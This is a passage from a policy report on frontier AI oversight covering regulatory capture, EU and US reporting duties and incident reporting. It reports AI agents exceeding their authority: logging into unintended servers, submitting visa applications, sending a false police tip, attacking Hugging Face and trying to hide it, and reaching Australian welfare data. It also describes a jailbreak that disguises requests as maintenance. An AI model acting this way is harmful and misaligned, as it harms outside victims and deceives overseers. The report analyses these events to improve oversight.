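Some developers want this kind of cooperation to go further. In September 2026, Google DeepMind and Anthropic argued that industry practices, developed alongside government oversight, could keep up with cybersecurity risks and prevent a competitive "race to the bottom" (Borak, 2026, *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI*). The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that each of the three leading developers has already retreated from, or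 worked around, its own safety commitments. Practices that companies help to write may be more realistic than those officials write alone, but companies can still abandon them when a competitor gets ahead.

### What capture means

Critics often call these arrangements regulatory capture, in which a regulator drifts towards serving the firms it regulates instead of the public. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally acquire regulation and run it for their own benefit. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, combines this argument with Mancur Olson's point that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups with little at stake.

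Suppose a safety rule would cost Larkfield €10 million and be worth 40 cents to each of 50 million people. The public would gain €20 million, twice what the company would lose. But Larkfield would spend millions to stop the rule, while hardly anyone would write a letter supporting it to gain 40 cents.

Dickinson concludes that governments should rarely write special laws for new technologies, because large companies will shape those laws. Courts can apply existing law on fraud and injury instead. Relying on courts would reduce the chance of regulatory capture, but lawsuits usually follow harm, which is too late for a regulator that needs information about an unreleased model.

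In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) count a policy as regulatory capture only if it goes against the public interest and industry influence caused it. This excludes good rules that companies persuaded regulators to adopt and bad rules that officials thought of themselves.

Researchers held 17 interviews with experts in January and February 2024 to find out how AI companies influence American policy. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. The experts worked in Congress, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States, and stayed anonymous so they could speak freely. The interviewer showed them a list of ways in which industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. Two researchers then coded the transcripts independently, and two others settled the disagreements.

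| Channel of influence | What companies do | Interviews that raised it, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Meet officials privately, or at dinners and briefings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Fund research or supply the computing power it needs | 10 |
| Information management | Hold back awkward facts and publicise flattering ones | 9 |
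| Status | Benefit from officials' respect for technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
| Media capture | Influence news coverage | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Give money, or favours such as speaking invitations | 4 |
| Information overload | Send officials more than they can assess | 1 |

Only one expert raised information overload, which Wagner calls information capture. That may be because few agencies were writing binding AI rules in early 2024, so companies had few rulemakings to overload with information. The experts worried far more about which questions officials were asking. A former congressional staffer said that companies like to fight "in the technical weeds", where they have statistics that officials lack. The staffer also recalled industry witnesses at a hearing who mixed "genuinely helpful information" with points that suited their employer.

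Most of the experts feared that regulatory capture would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed the older theory that big companies want strict rules to keep out competitors, and one of them thought it did not apply because billion-dollar training runs already keep out small firms. Most did not think that companies had captured American AI policy, although many worried about how much influence the companies had.

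These are informed opinions about influence, and the researchers did not measure its effects. They also chose not to contact anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI, so the study lacks the companies' own account of their aims. Because the interviewer supplied the list of channels, the counts partly reflect which channels it included.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) identified 27 patterns of corporate capture and looked for them in 100 news articles published around the EU's negotiations on the AI Act and three international AI summits. They found 249 examples. The most common involved arguments such as "regulation stifles innovation", and companies' violations or contentious readings of existing law. The count reflects how often journalists reported such behaviour, but an executive's public argument that a rule is too strict leads to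 capture only if officials give way and the public is worse off.

Deciding whether the public is worse off is itself difficult. Wei and colleagues asked their experts what AI regulation was for and got 14 different answers. The change to the EU's Code looks like capture to someone who thinks developers should have to assess discrimination, but like an improvement to someone who wanted the Code to concentrate on catastrophes.

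### How often each side gets a meeting

Wei and colleagues report that the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120% in 2023, and that industry had hired 85% of them. Of the registered meetings that senior members of the European Commission held on AI that year, 77% were with industry.

In 2025, technology companies and their associations declared spending about €151 million a year on lobbying the EU, up from about €113 million in 2023, though only part of this concerned AI. In the United States, OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023.

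These figures measure access, which does not guarantee success. In November 2023, Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* argued that technology companies had used their access to top officials to largely prevent requirements for foundation models, the large models on which other AI products run. But a month later, negotiators agreed on an AI Act that imposed requirements on such models.

The figures also combine very different meetings. An engineer explaining a broken filter and a lobbyist asking for a weaker definition each count as one industry meeting. If a regulator cut both kinds of meeting to balance the numbers, it would lose the technical information it needed most.

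### Registers, minutes and money for critics

Wei and colleagues recommend more transparency, stronger ethics rules, better access for civil society, independent funding and more technical expertise outside industry. A public register of meetings is the easiest reform to introduce. The Commission already discloses its senior officials' meetings with lobbyists, and has included heads of unit since 2025. But the chairs of the Code were outside experts, so a register of officials' meetings might not have covered theirs. A register would also be of little use for an agency like AISI that talks to developers every day. It would record that Larkfield spent an hour discussing "AI safety", but not that a charity asked for a meeting and never got one.

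Published minutes would reveal more, and would let a campaign group reply to Larkfield's suggested wording before the rule became final. But full minutes of the meeting about the broken filter would help attackers, and Larkfield might send a lawyer next time instead of an engineer. A regulator could avoid this by keeping technical weaknesses confidential but publishing every request to change a rule, with the name of whoever made it. Companies would sometimes use a confidential weakness to argue for a looser rule. Officials could then publish the request and say that part of the reason was confidential.

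The complaint about exclusive access to the Code's last draft has a simpler remedy. If a company may see a new version, all other participants can receive it the same day. Sharing it takes almost no effort, and a draft rule contains no trade secrets.

Public money could help critics take part. If following the Code from September 2024 to July 2025 took half the time of a specialist paid €100,000 a year, it would cost about €42,000. That is trivial for a large developer but could be a large share of a small charity's budget. Paying for 20 groups would cost about €830,000. If the government chose the groups, it might prefer polite ones, so it would be safer to use an independent foundation or a lottery among qualified applicants.

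With that money, a charity could hire someone able to see what was wrong with the phrase "as released, using ordinary requests". The charity would still need Larkfield's record of the 70 break-ins to prove that the wording mattered.

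## Reporting duties and formal demands for information

A regulator with legal powers can require information from Larkfield rather than wait for the company to mention the 70 break-ins. Legislators can impose a standing duty, requiring every developer above a certain size to report the same kinds of information at set times. They can also let the regulator send a formal information request to one company.

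A standing duty requires developers to come forward, so it can reveal a model that the regulator has never heard of. But legislators fix the questions in advance, so a developer need not mention a test that the legislators did not foresee. A formal request can be much more precise, provided the official knows enough to ask. For example, an official could ask Larkfield for the logs of every Harbour run, including those that disguised the requests as maintenance, and then follow up on the answer. Larkfield would have to say whether it had run such a test. Without the request, its silence could mean either that the result was bad or that there was no result.

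Neither method works without a deadline, a penalty and a real chance that someone will discover a false answer. Suppose Larkfield has a worldwide turnover of €2 billion, and revealing the break-ins would cause a delay to its model that costs €20 million. Under the EU's AI Act, the largest fine for hiding them would be 3% of turnover, or €60 million. A company that cared only about money would hide them unless it thought the chance of that fine was above one in three. In California, the largest fine is $1 million per violation, so a single fine would not deter Larkfield even if discovery were certain. Real companies also worry about lawsuits and their reputations, but regulators seldom impose the maximum fine. Inspections help because they make discovery more likely.

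### What the EU's AI Act requires

Since 2 August 2025, the EU AI Act has required any company that puts a new general-purpose model on the EU market to keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model. The company must also inform companies that build products on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Companies have until August 2027 to do this for older models, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025). A company has to send its technical documentation to the AI Office only if the Office asks, so for most models the Act does not ensure that any official reads it.

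Companies have further duties if a model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model does so if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in California. The company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure, or of learning that it will, though it can argue that its model should be exempt. It must also test the model, reduce the risks, secure the model against theft and report serious incidents. Developers submit documents confidentially through a platform that the Commission provides.

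Companies that signed the Code of Practice send the AI Office a framework describing how they manage risk, and a more detailed report on each model they release. Meta, which refused to sign, must show in some other way that it complies. In guidelines quoted in *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), the Commission warns that companies outside the Code may receive more requests for information, because the AI Office will know less about how they comply.

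Article 91 of the EU AI Act allows the Commission to request a model's documentation and any other information it needs to judge whether the developer is complying. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of its request, list the information required, set a deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92 or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from the Scientific Panel. The law firm CMS reports that the draft rules for evaluations would let the Commission require access to a model's source code, weights and hosting infrastructure. With that access, officials could run Harbour with the maintenance disguise themselves.

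The Commission can order a company to fix a problem, restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the Commission can also accept a company's promises to reduce a systemic risk and make them legally binding. Article 101 lets it fine companies up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Lawfare gives a lower maximum, 1% or €7.5 million, for companies that ignore a request or refuse access. Those figures match Article 99, which covers misleading answers to national authorities. In the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 101 has one maximum for all these offences.

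### The AI Office's first requests

The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on models on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties themselves began. It sent its first formal requests on Monday 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers in the EU. *AI Round-Up* (Wright, 2026) gives the same date. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but that must be wrong because journalists were already reporting the requests on the 26th. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, published that weekend.

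*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests. Some accounts say that more than 30 received questions about copyright alone, but the figures Virkkunen gave in October fit Borak's lower total better. She said that about ten companies with the most advanced models had received questions about safety and about 20 had received questions about copyright, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*.

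The Commission did not at first name the recipients of its requests. In August, Virkkunen said that some developers did not get one because the Commission had been in close contact with them for months. In October, she confirmed that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

Virkkunen described the safety questions in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026). The Commission mainly wanted to know how developers prevent people or an AI from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor a model's use after release. It sent guidance on how outside evaluations should work along with the requests.

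Those questions concern Larkfield's procedures more than its test results, so it could answer all of them honestly without mentioning the 70 break-ins. But the Commission has not published the letters and may have asked for more than Virkkunen described. Mätzler says that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55, which include testing.

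The letters were titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition investigations, a company may ignore a simple request, although the Commission can fine it for a misleading reply. It must answer only if the Commission requires it to by formal decision. Mondaq describes the same distinction for some AI systems that the AI Office supervises, but Article 91, which covers models, does not include it. Under Article 91, the provider "shall supply the information requested", and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply. Virkkunen had said before August that requests for information "will become mandatory" once the new powers began, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

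The requests were therefore legally binding, despite their title. It is less clear how soon the Commission would fine a company for ignoring one. Euractiv reports that the Commission would send a second request first. Article 91 does not require one, so the Commission probably chose this procedure itself, and "simple" may just mean that the request is the first step.

Neither the Commission nor the companies appear to have published any answers. Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) describes the requests as a step that can lead to formal investigations. Until the Commission opens an investigation or publishes its findings, outsiders cannot tell whether the requests produced anything the companies would not have volunteered.

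### What American states require

The main state laws on frontier AI rely more on standing duties to report than on requests for information. The table compares the routine reports they require with those required in the EU. It leaves out incident reports.

| Law | What developers report | Who receives it | Start date | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Notice of each model with systemic risk; technical documentation when asked | AI Office | Duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
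| California's SB 53 | Safety framework and a report on each new model | The public | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| | Summaries of risks from internal use | Office of Emergency Services | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as in California, plus registration | The public and DIGIT, the state's AI office | January 2027 | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |

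SB 53 covers companies that have trained a model with at least 10²⁶ operations, or have started to. Most of the routine duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The state can fine a company that breaks its own framework, which gives a cautious company a reason to promise less in it.

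Large developers must also send the state a confidential summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use" of their models. The summary is usually due every three months, though Kodama and Chen quote a clause that lets the developer set another reasonable schedule. Because the duty covers "any assessment", a company that has assessed little has little to summarise. The state receives only a summary, so Larkfield could write that its model "showed some weakness to disguised requests" and leave out the figure of 70 in 200.

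New York's law has nearly identical rules on internal use, but it requires more detail in the frameworks. It also requires large developers to register with the state before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model there, and to renew the registration every two years.

### The federal duty that ended in 2025

For a short time, the US government had a right to more detailed information than either state. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to require companies to report on the largest models. They had to tell the Commerce Department about current and planned training, how they protected the weights, and how the models performed in red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm. Companies that acquired very large computing clusters also had to report them.

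The order would probably have required Larkfield to report the 70 break-ins, because its maintenance disguise was a red-team test. In September 2024, the department proposed a permanent system that combined a standing duty to report with formal requests for information. Every quarter, developers would report any large training runs planned for the next six months. Officials would then send questions, and the developers would have 30 days to answer. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had finished the rule.

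As of September 2026, no US federal law required developers in general to disclose dangerous behaviour they found in testing, according to CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*. Senators were discussing a bill that would let the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable precautions, and send in government auditors. Business Standard's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass, since Trump had said existing powers were enough.

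The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer protection law and can act against companies that mislead people about the safety of their products. It can compel a company to hand over documents and answer questions in writing, and it can go to court if the company refuses. In 2025, it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they assessed the safety of chatbots that act as companions. On 30 September 2026, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. It is unclear what information the FTC has demanded from them.

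The FTC can do the most when a company has made a claim that officials can check. If Larkfield advertised the 194 refusals but did not disclose the 70 break-ins, the FTC could investigate whether the company had deceived its customers. The agency would have a weaker case if Larkfield had never mentioned cyberattacks. An investigation into deception can uncover results that a company has withheld, but it may also lead companies to say less in public.

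### Needing the facts in order to ask for them

Before officials can demand facts about a model, they may have to show that the law covers it. Coverage can depend on how much computing power went into training the model, what it can do and whether the company uses it for real work. If the company has never given outsiders access to the model, only the company knows these facts.

Kwon and Casper illustrate this circular problem with a federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. The bill would let the Energy Department demand a developer's code, training data and model weights, but officials would first have to know which company to ask. It would also ban developers from deploying a model until they comply, but it defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company. A developer could therefore use a powerful model internally for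 years without complying. The government would find out only if an employee spoke up or the company released the model.

The problem is less severe for a well-known company. The AI Office knows from public information that OpenAI makes general-purpose models, so it could ask OpenAI to list every model it has trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, including unreleased ones, and then ask about each. That would avoid most of the circularity in practice.

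OpenAI might reply that the AI Office has no authority over its unreleased models, because the Act's rules cover models that a company has placed on the market. Kwon and Casper think that most internal models still count. They point to a passage in the Act's preamble that treats a model as on the market once its developer builds it into an AI system and puts that system into service, which may include using it inside the company. This interpretation is untested, and a company that rejected it could refuse to answer and keep using the model during the legal dispute. Even if the interpretation is right, signatories of the Code must send the AI Office a detailed report only when they put a model on the market. For a purely internal model, the Office would mainly receive the company's general framework.

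California and New York avoid part of this dispute by naming internal use in their laws. But both laws require developers to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, and neither defines the word. Suppose five engineers at Larkfield try a new model in March and 500 rely on it by June. No single day marks the start of extensive use, so Larkfield can choose when its review is due.

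### Does registration solve the problem?

New York knows from registration which companies to ask, while California has to work this out for itself. But if Larkfield registered while running three internal models, one of them far more capable than anything it sells, the state would know about the company but not the models. A company that should have registered but did not is as hard to find as before, although the state could penalise it if it discovered the failure.

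A register of models would reveal more. The EU's duty to notify the Commission about each model with systemic risk comes close to one, with the same uncertainty about internal models. Models that keep changing are a problem for any such register. Kwon and Casper describe a model that a company assesses in January and then adjusts every day in February, adding tools and training it on new data. By March it may be much more capable, but if the company judges each change too small to report, the regulator won't learn of the changes until the next quarterly summary. A company can also split one model into several versions for different teams, which may each develop differently.

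One way to reduce the company's discretion is to require a report once it has used a certain amount of computing power to run a model. Kwon and Casper note that this would be harder to evade than a rule based on the company's own judgement, but computing power is only a rough guide to danger. A regulator could check the figure with Larkfield's cloud provider, if Larkfield uses one. It could not make this check on a developer that uses its own data centres.

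In October 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that developers disclose how they use AI to build new models (DiMolfetta, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, 2026). The group had outlined a similar duty in August in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026). Developers would report confidentially to the federal government every quarter and whenever something important changed, so that the government's reviews would not miss advances that had not yet reached the public.

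This proposal targets a use of internal models that existing reports describe poorly. A summary of catastrophic risk might not mention that AI had begun doing half of Larkfield's research, if Larkfield considered this safe. But the proposal would have the same weakness as current laws if each company decided which changes were important. Legislators could instead set the triggers, using measures like those that Charnock and colleagues suggest. For example, if the share of training changes reviewed by a human expert fell by a quarter, a developer might have to report it within a week. The proposal also needs Congress to act, and it would still cover only the developers that the government had identified.

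### Checking the answers with employees and customers

Employees can tell a regulator that an internal model exists or that a developer's answer is false. Nobody else outside management is likely to know about the 70 break-ins. In the EU, employees can report suspected breaches of the AI Act through the Commission's whistleblower tool, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. Since August 2026, those whose contracts fall under EU law have also been legally protected from retaliation for reporting breaches of the Act.

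Many people who train frontier models work in California, where SB 53 gives its strongest protection to employees who assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. These employees can report a catastrophic danger to the state's Attorney General or a federal authority even if the company has broken no law. An older law protects other employees in California, but only if they reasonably believe their employer has broken a law or regulation.

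Suppose an engineer on Larkfield's training team, who has no responsibility for risk, learns about the break-ins. A weak safeguard is not illegal in itself, so the engineer's protection could depend on what Larkfield has promised. If Larkfield promised in its framework not to release a model that fails Harbour, and it releases this one anyway, reporting the failure means reporting a violation. If it promised only to "consider" test results, the engineer is in a much weaker position. A vague framework therefore makes it harder for the state to fine Larkfield and riskier for its staff to report problems.

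Kwon and Casper add that an employee has to recognise a problem, understand that it matters to a regulator and accept a risk to their career before reporting it. New York's law has no whistleblower protection of its own. An employee who reports one alarming event may not tell officials much about what normally happens inside the company, which they need to know to judge how unusual the event was.

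The Commission has also opened a channel for downstream companies, which build products on a developer's model, to report developers they suspect of breaking the Act. Suppose a bank builds a customer service agent on Larkfield's model and finds that the agent will probe the bank's own network when someone describes the task as maintenance. The bank could tell the AI Office, which could then ask Larkfield whether it had seen the same behavior in testing. If Larkfield had already told the Office that its safeguards were sound, the bank's report would give the Office a reason to evaluate the model.

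But the bank sees only the released model and depends on Larkfield to explain how it works. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that AI agents widen the existing knowledge gaps between the companies that make models, those that build systems on them and those that use the systems. When an agent misbehaves, the bank may not be able to tell whether the fault lies in the model or in its own software. It may also hesitate to accuse a supplier that would be expensive to replace. The AI Office could keep the bank's name from Larkfield, but if only one customer uses the model that way, Larkfield could probably guess who had complained.

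## Incident reports

An incident report is a formal notice to an authority about something that has gone wrong, or nearly has. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes such reports from the continuous exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers and governments.

Suppose Larkfield, an AI developer, starts a long training run with 40 copies of its model working together, a setup it has never tested. Several copies log in to a supplier's server they were never meant to reach. A regulator will hear about it only if Larkfield notices the login, decides it counts as an incident and sends a report. Someone then has to find the cause and tell other developers, or the same thing may happen to them.

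### Noticing the incident

MeriTalk reports that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing between May and August 2026. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, adds that the department processed none of them and said the agents had not compromised its systems. Anthropic itself told the government about the applications and disclosed them publicly in October. It is unclear when the company noticed them, but if it had caught the first one in May, it could probably have prevented most of the others.

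Anthropic also disclosed that one of its models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July. The company did not notice for 72 days, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, and it told the police in early October. About nine tenths of the delay therefore came before the company knew about the incident. A legal deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident could have shortened only the remaining tenth.

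Reuters, in a report carried by CNA, found that developers often disclosed their agents' breakouts weeks or months late, and in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them. In the TechRadar article, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga counts roughly 30 incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party. He thinks the true number is probably over 80. His company sells help with such incidents.

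Victims can sometimes report an incident first. NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which sets out October's ten voluntary practices, advises developers to give outsiders a channel for reporting incidents to them. But Larkfield's supplier might see only an unfamiliar login, with no sign that an AI agent was responsible or whose agent it was. The Mitiga executive objects that the practices address developers and evaluators, although none of the victims he lists was training or evaluating an agent at the time. He advises potential victims to keep their own logs where agents cannot alter them.

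### Deciding whether it counts

A company that notices an incident must then decide whether the law covers it. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no agreed definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. The laws in the table cover less than the paper's own working definition, which includes both events that caused harm and events that could have but did not (near misses).

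| Rules | What developers report | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Deaths or injuries after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, or after loss of control; catastrophic harm; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority in the 24-hour cases |
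| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as in California | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | DIGIT |
| EU AI Act | Deaths and serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights law | "Without undue delay" | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious incidents under the Act, including serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for deaths, 15 for most other harm | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
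| US federal process under Emil Michael | Breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems; exact scope undecided | None announced | Undecided |

California sets a high threshold for incident reports. Catastrophic harm means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Deception by a model counts only if the model uses it to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, and the deception shows that a catastrophe has become materially more likely. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

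OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, on 11–13 July 2026, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. California officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance. OpenAI did notify the EU. If the company treated the attack as a serious cybersecurity breach, the Code would have given it five days, until 25 July, to report it.

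The deception category was probably the only one in California's SB 53 that might have applied. IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'* reports that investigators found the agents had tried to hide what they had done. That could look like an attempt to defeat OpenAI's monitoring, but someone would still have had to argue that it made a catastrophe more likely. The developer makes that judgement first, and officials may never see the cases it rejects.

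NIST's definition of an "SI control incident" would cover far more, because it includes significant uninstructed actions that affect nobody outside the company. (SI, for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI.) Hoefer thinks the visa applications fit the definition. Larkfield's unauthorised login would probably fit too, though it would be well below California's threshold. If a filter had blocked the login at the last moment, NIST would call it a near miss.

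But developers have to judge what counts as "significant". NIST lists a severity scale for incidents as future work and advises each developer to write its own criteria in the meantime. Larkfield could therefore classify its login as minor because the copies changed nothing on the supplier's server, while another developer might report the same event as serious.

### Notifying the government in time

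In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to data from Services Australia, which runs welfare payments and the Medicare health scheme, and to three other systems. UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, citing The Guardian, reports that OpenAI learned of this in August but did not tell the Australian government until mid-September. TechRadar puts the total delay at 84 days. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the privacy consequences minor and said there was no indication that the agent had obtained citizens' personal data.

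Australia did not specifically require AI developers to report such incidents. A deadline could have helped, because OpenAI knew about the problem for at least two weeks before it told the government. If OpenAI learned of the access on 31 August, a 72-hour deadline would have expired on 3 September. A 15-day deadline would have expired on 15 September, so it might not have changed anything. California's second expert panel has proposed a 48-hour deadline.

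The incident led to an urgent review, and the Australian government accepted all 18 of its recommendations. Under them, the government will consider making it mandatory to report misbehaving models and cyber incidents involving autonomous agents within fixed times. It will also consider requiring developers to keep safety controls throughout a model's life, manage serious risks, allow independent assessments, publish safety frameworks and respond when standards change. Albanese said that Australia would set up an AI safety regulator. The government agreed only to consider these duties, so developers still did not know what they would have to report, or when.

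The review also recommended that officials consider a new crime of failing to prevent harm. A developer could be guilty if it had not taken reasonable precautions and its model did something harmful. This might make companies more careful, but reporting some incidents would then mean admitting to a crime.

Short deadlines produce less complete reports. Three days after the login, Larkfield might know which server its agents reached but not why. The EU's Code deals with this by calling for an initial report, updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. A regulator can then warn possible victims before the company has a final explanation.

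### Is there a federal duty to report?

The Super Intelligence Force declared on 9 October that developers must disclose incidents, and some accounts therefore describe federal reporting as mandatory. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported that the task force held its first formal meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter. At that meeting, it assigned Emil Michael, a senior Defense Department official and one of its vice chairs, to build a reporting system.

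No general federal reporting duty was in force by mid-November. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) cites Bloomberg for a White House account that the October meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. Two days later, MeriTalk said the task force was still considering mandatory reporting. IBTimes UK found that the administration had announced no requirement by the November meeting. To bind developers in general, the government would need to act under a law, as President Biden did with the Defense Production Act.

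Existing laws can still require reports of some incidents. A cyberattack, for example, may trigger a reporting duty that applies to companies in general, whether or not AI was involved. Under NIST's practices, developers should meet those obligations first, then volunteer information about AI incidents and near misses to CAISI and the National Security Agency. National Law Review adds that the voluntary reports should explain the agent's unsanctioned actions and which systems it compromised. An ordinary cyber report might record that someone entered the supplier's server without mentioning that Larkfield's agents had begun to cooperate unexpectedly.

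Michael's system is meant to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. On 12 November he told the task force about progress on national standards for developers' incident reports, but he had not published any standards, so it is unclear whether the system will cover near misses or who will be able to read the reports. NIST separately plans to update its main guide to incident response and create a community for exchanging lessons, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

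Anthropic has drafted a federal bill that would require large developers to report major safety incidents to the Commerce Department, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Outside evaluators registered with the department would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill. The bill would also override some state laws on incident reporting, so whether officials learned more overall would depend on where Congress set the federal threshold. The bill was still an early draft in November and was one of several competing proposals.

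### Punishment and protection

The task force's leaders warned AI companies in October that "delayed notification" would not be tolerated. Jay Clayton, the task force's chair, said of developers whose products hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible." *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) describes the administration as embracing legal liability to enforce AI safety.

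At its meeting on 12 November, the task force urged government agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months, with a possible extension, according to an unnamed official who spoke to Bloomberg. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني* relays the official's account. Bloomberg presented the proposal as an incentive for AI companies to report serious incidents and as a shift away from threats of punishment.

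In other accounts of the meeting, the relief is meant for different companies. Reuters reported that the administration's statement concerned providers of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, that disclose weaknesses and attacks. Geller likewise reports in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* that the task force wanted regulators to spare companies whose defences AI had overwhelmed. On that reading, the supplier whose server Larkfield's agents entered would get relief, but Larkfield might not. The October warning to developers would then be compatible with the November relief, which would be mainly for victims.

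Regulators still have to decide how to treat a developer that reports its own incident. Suppose Larkfield faces a $10 million fine for the login, however officials learn about it, and another $20 million if it knowingly hides the incident. It thinks there is a 30% chance that someone else will expose what happened. Reporting would cost $10 million, while hiding would cost $9 million on average (30% of $30 million), so a company that cared only about money would hide the incident.

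Officials could double the fine for hiding to $40 million. Hiding would then cost $15 million on average, so Larkfield would report. But the fine for hiding applies only to incidents that the company knows about. If Larkfield never noticed the login, it would face a 30% chance of the basic $10 million fine, or $3 million on average. That is $7 million less than it would pay if it noticed the login and reported it, so Larkfield might cut back its monitoring.

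Alternatively, officials could leave the fine for hiding at $20 million and cut the basic fine to $2 million for companies that report promptly. Larkfield would then rather report the incident than hide it, and rather notice it than miss it, since $2 million is less than $3 million. But it would also pay less when its agents misbehave, so it would have less reason to prevent the next incident. Real companies have more reason to monitor than this example suggests, because they also want to catch incidents before they grow. Lawsuits from victims, however, could make an early report cost far more than any fine.

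According to Hoefer, companies worry about those lawsuits because a candid report sets out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time. Another developer needs this information to prevent a similar incident, but a prosecutor or a victim's lawyer also needs it to prove that the company was careless.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives companies some legal protection when they share information about digital threats. As of November, it was due to lapse in early December unless Congress extended it again. Even if Congress did, the Act might not protect reports of AI incidents that involve no intrusion into a computer system, such as a false tip to the police.

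Critics of liability relief fear that it will protect companies from the consequences of bad security. *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement*, from the privacy group EPIC, objects to a Senate proposal that would limit the liability of large technology firms and the states' power to act against them. That proposal is broader than a discount for prompt reporting, because a regulator could reduce the fine it imposes without taking away a victim's right to sue.

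### What aviation's experience supports

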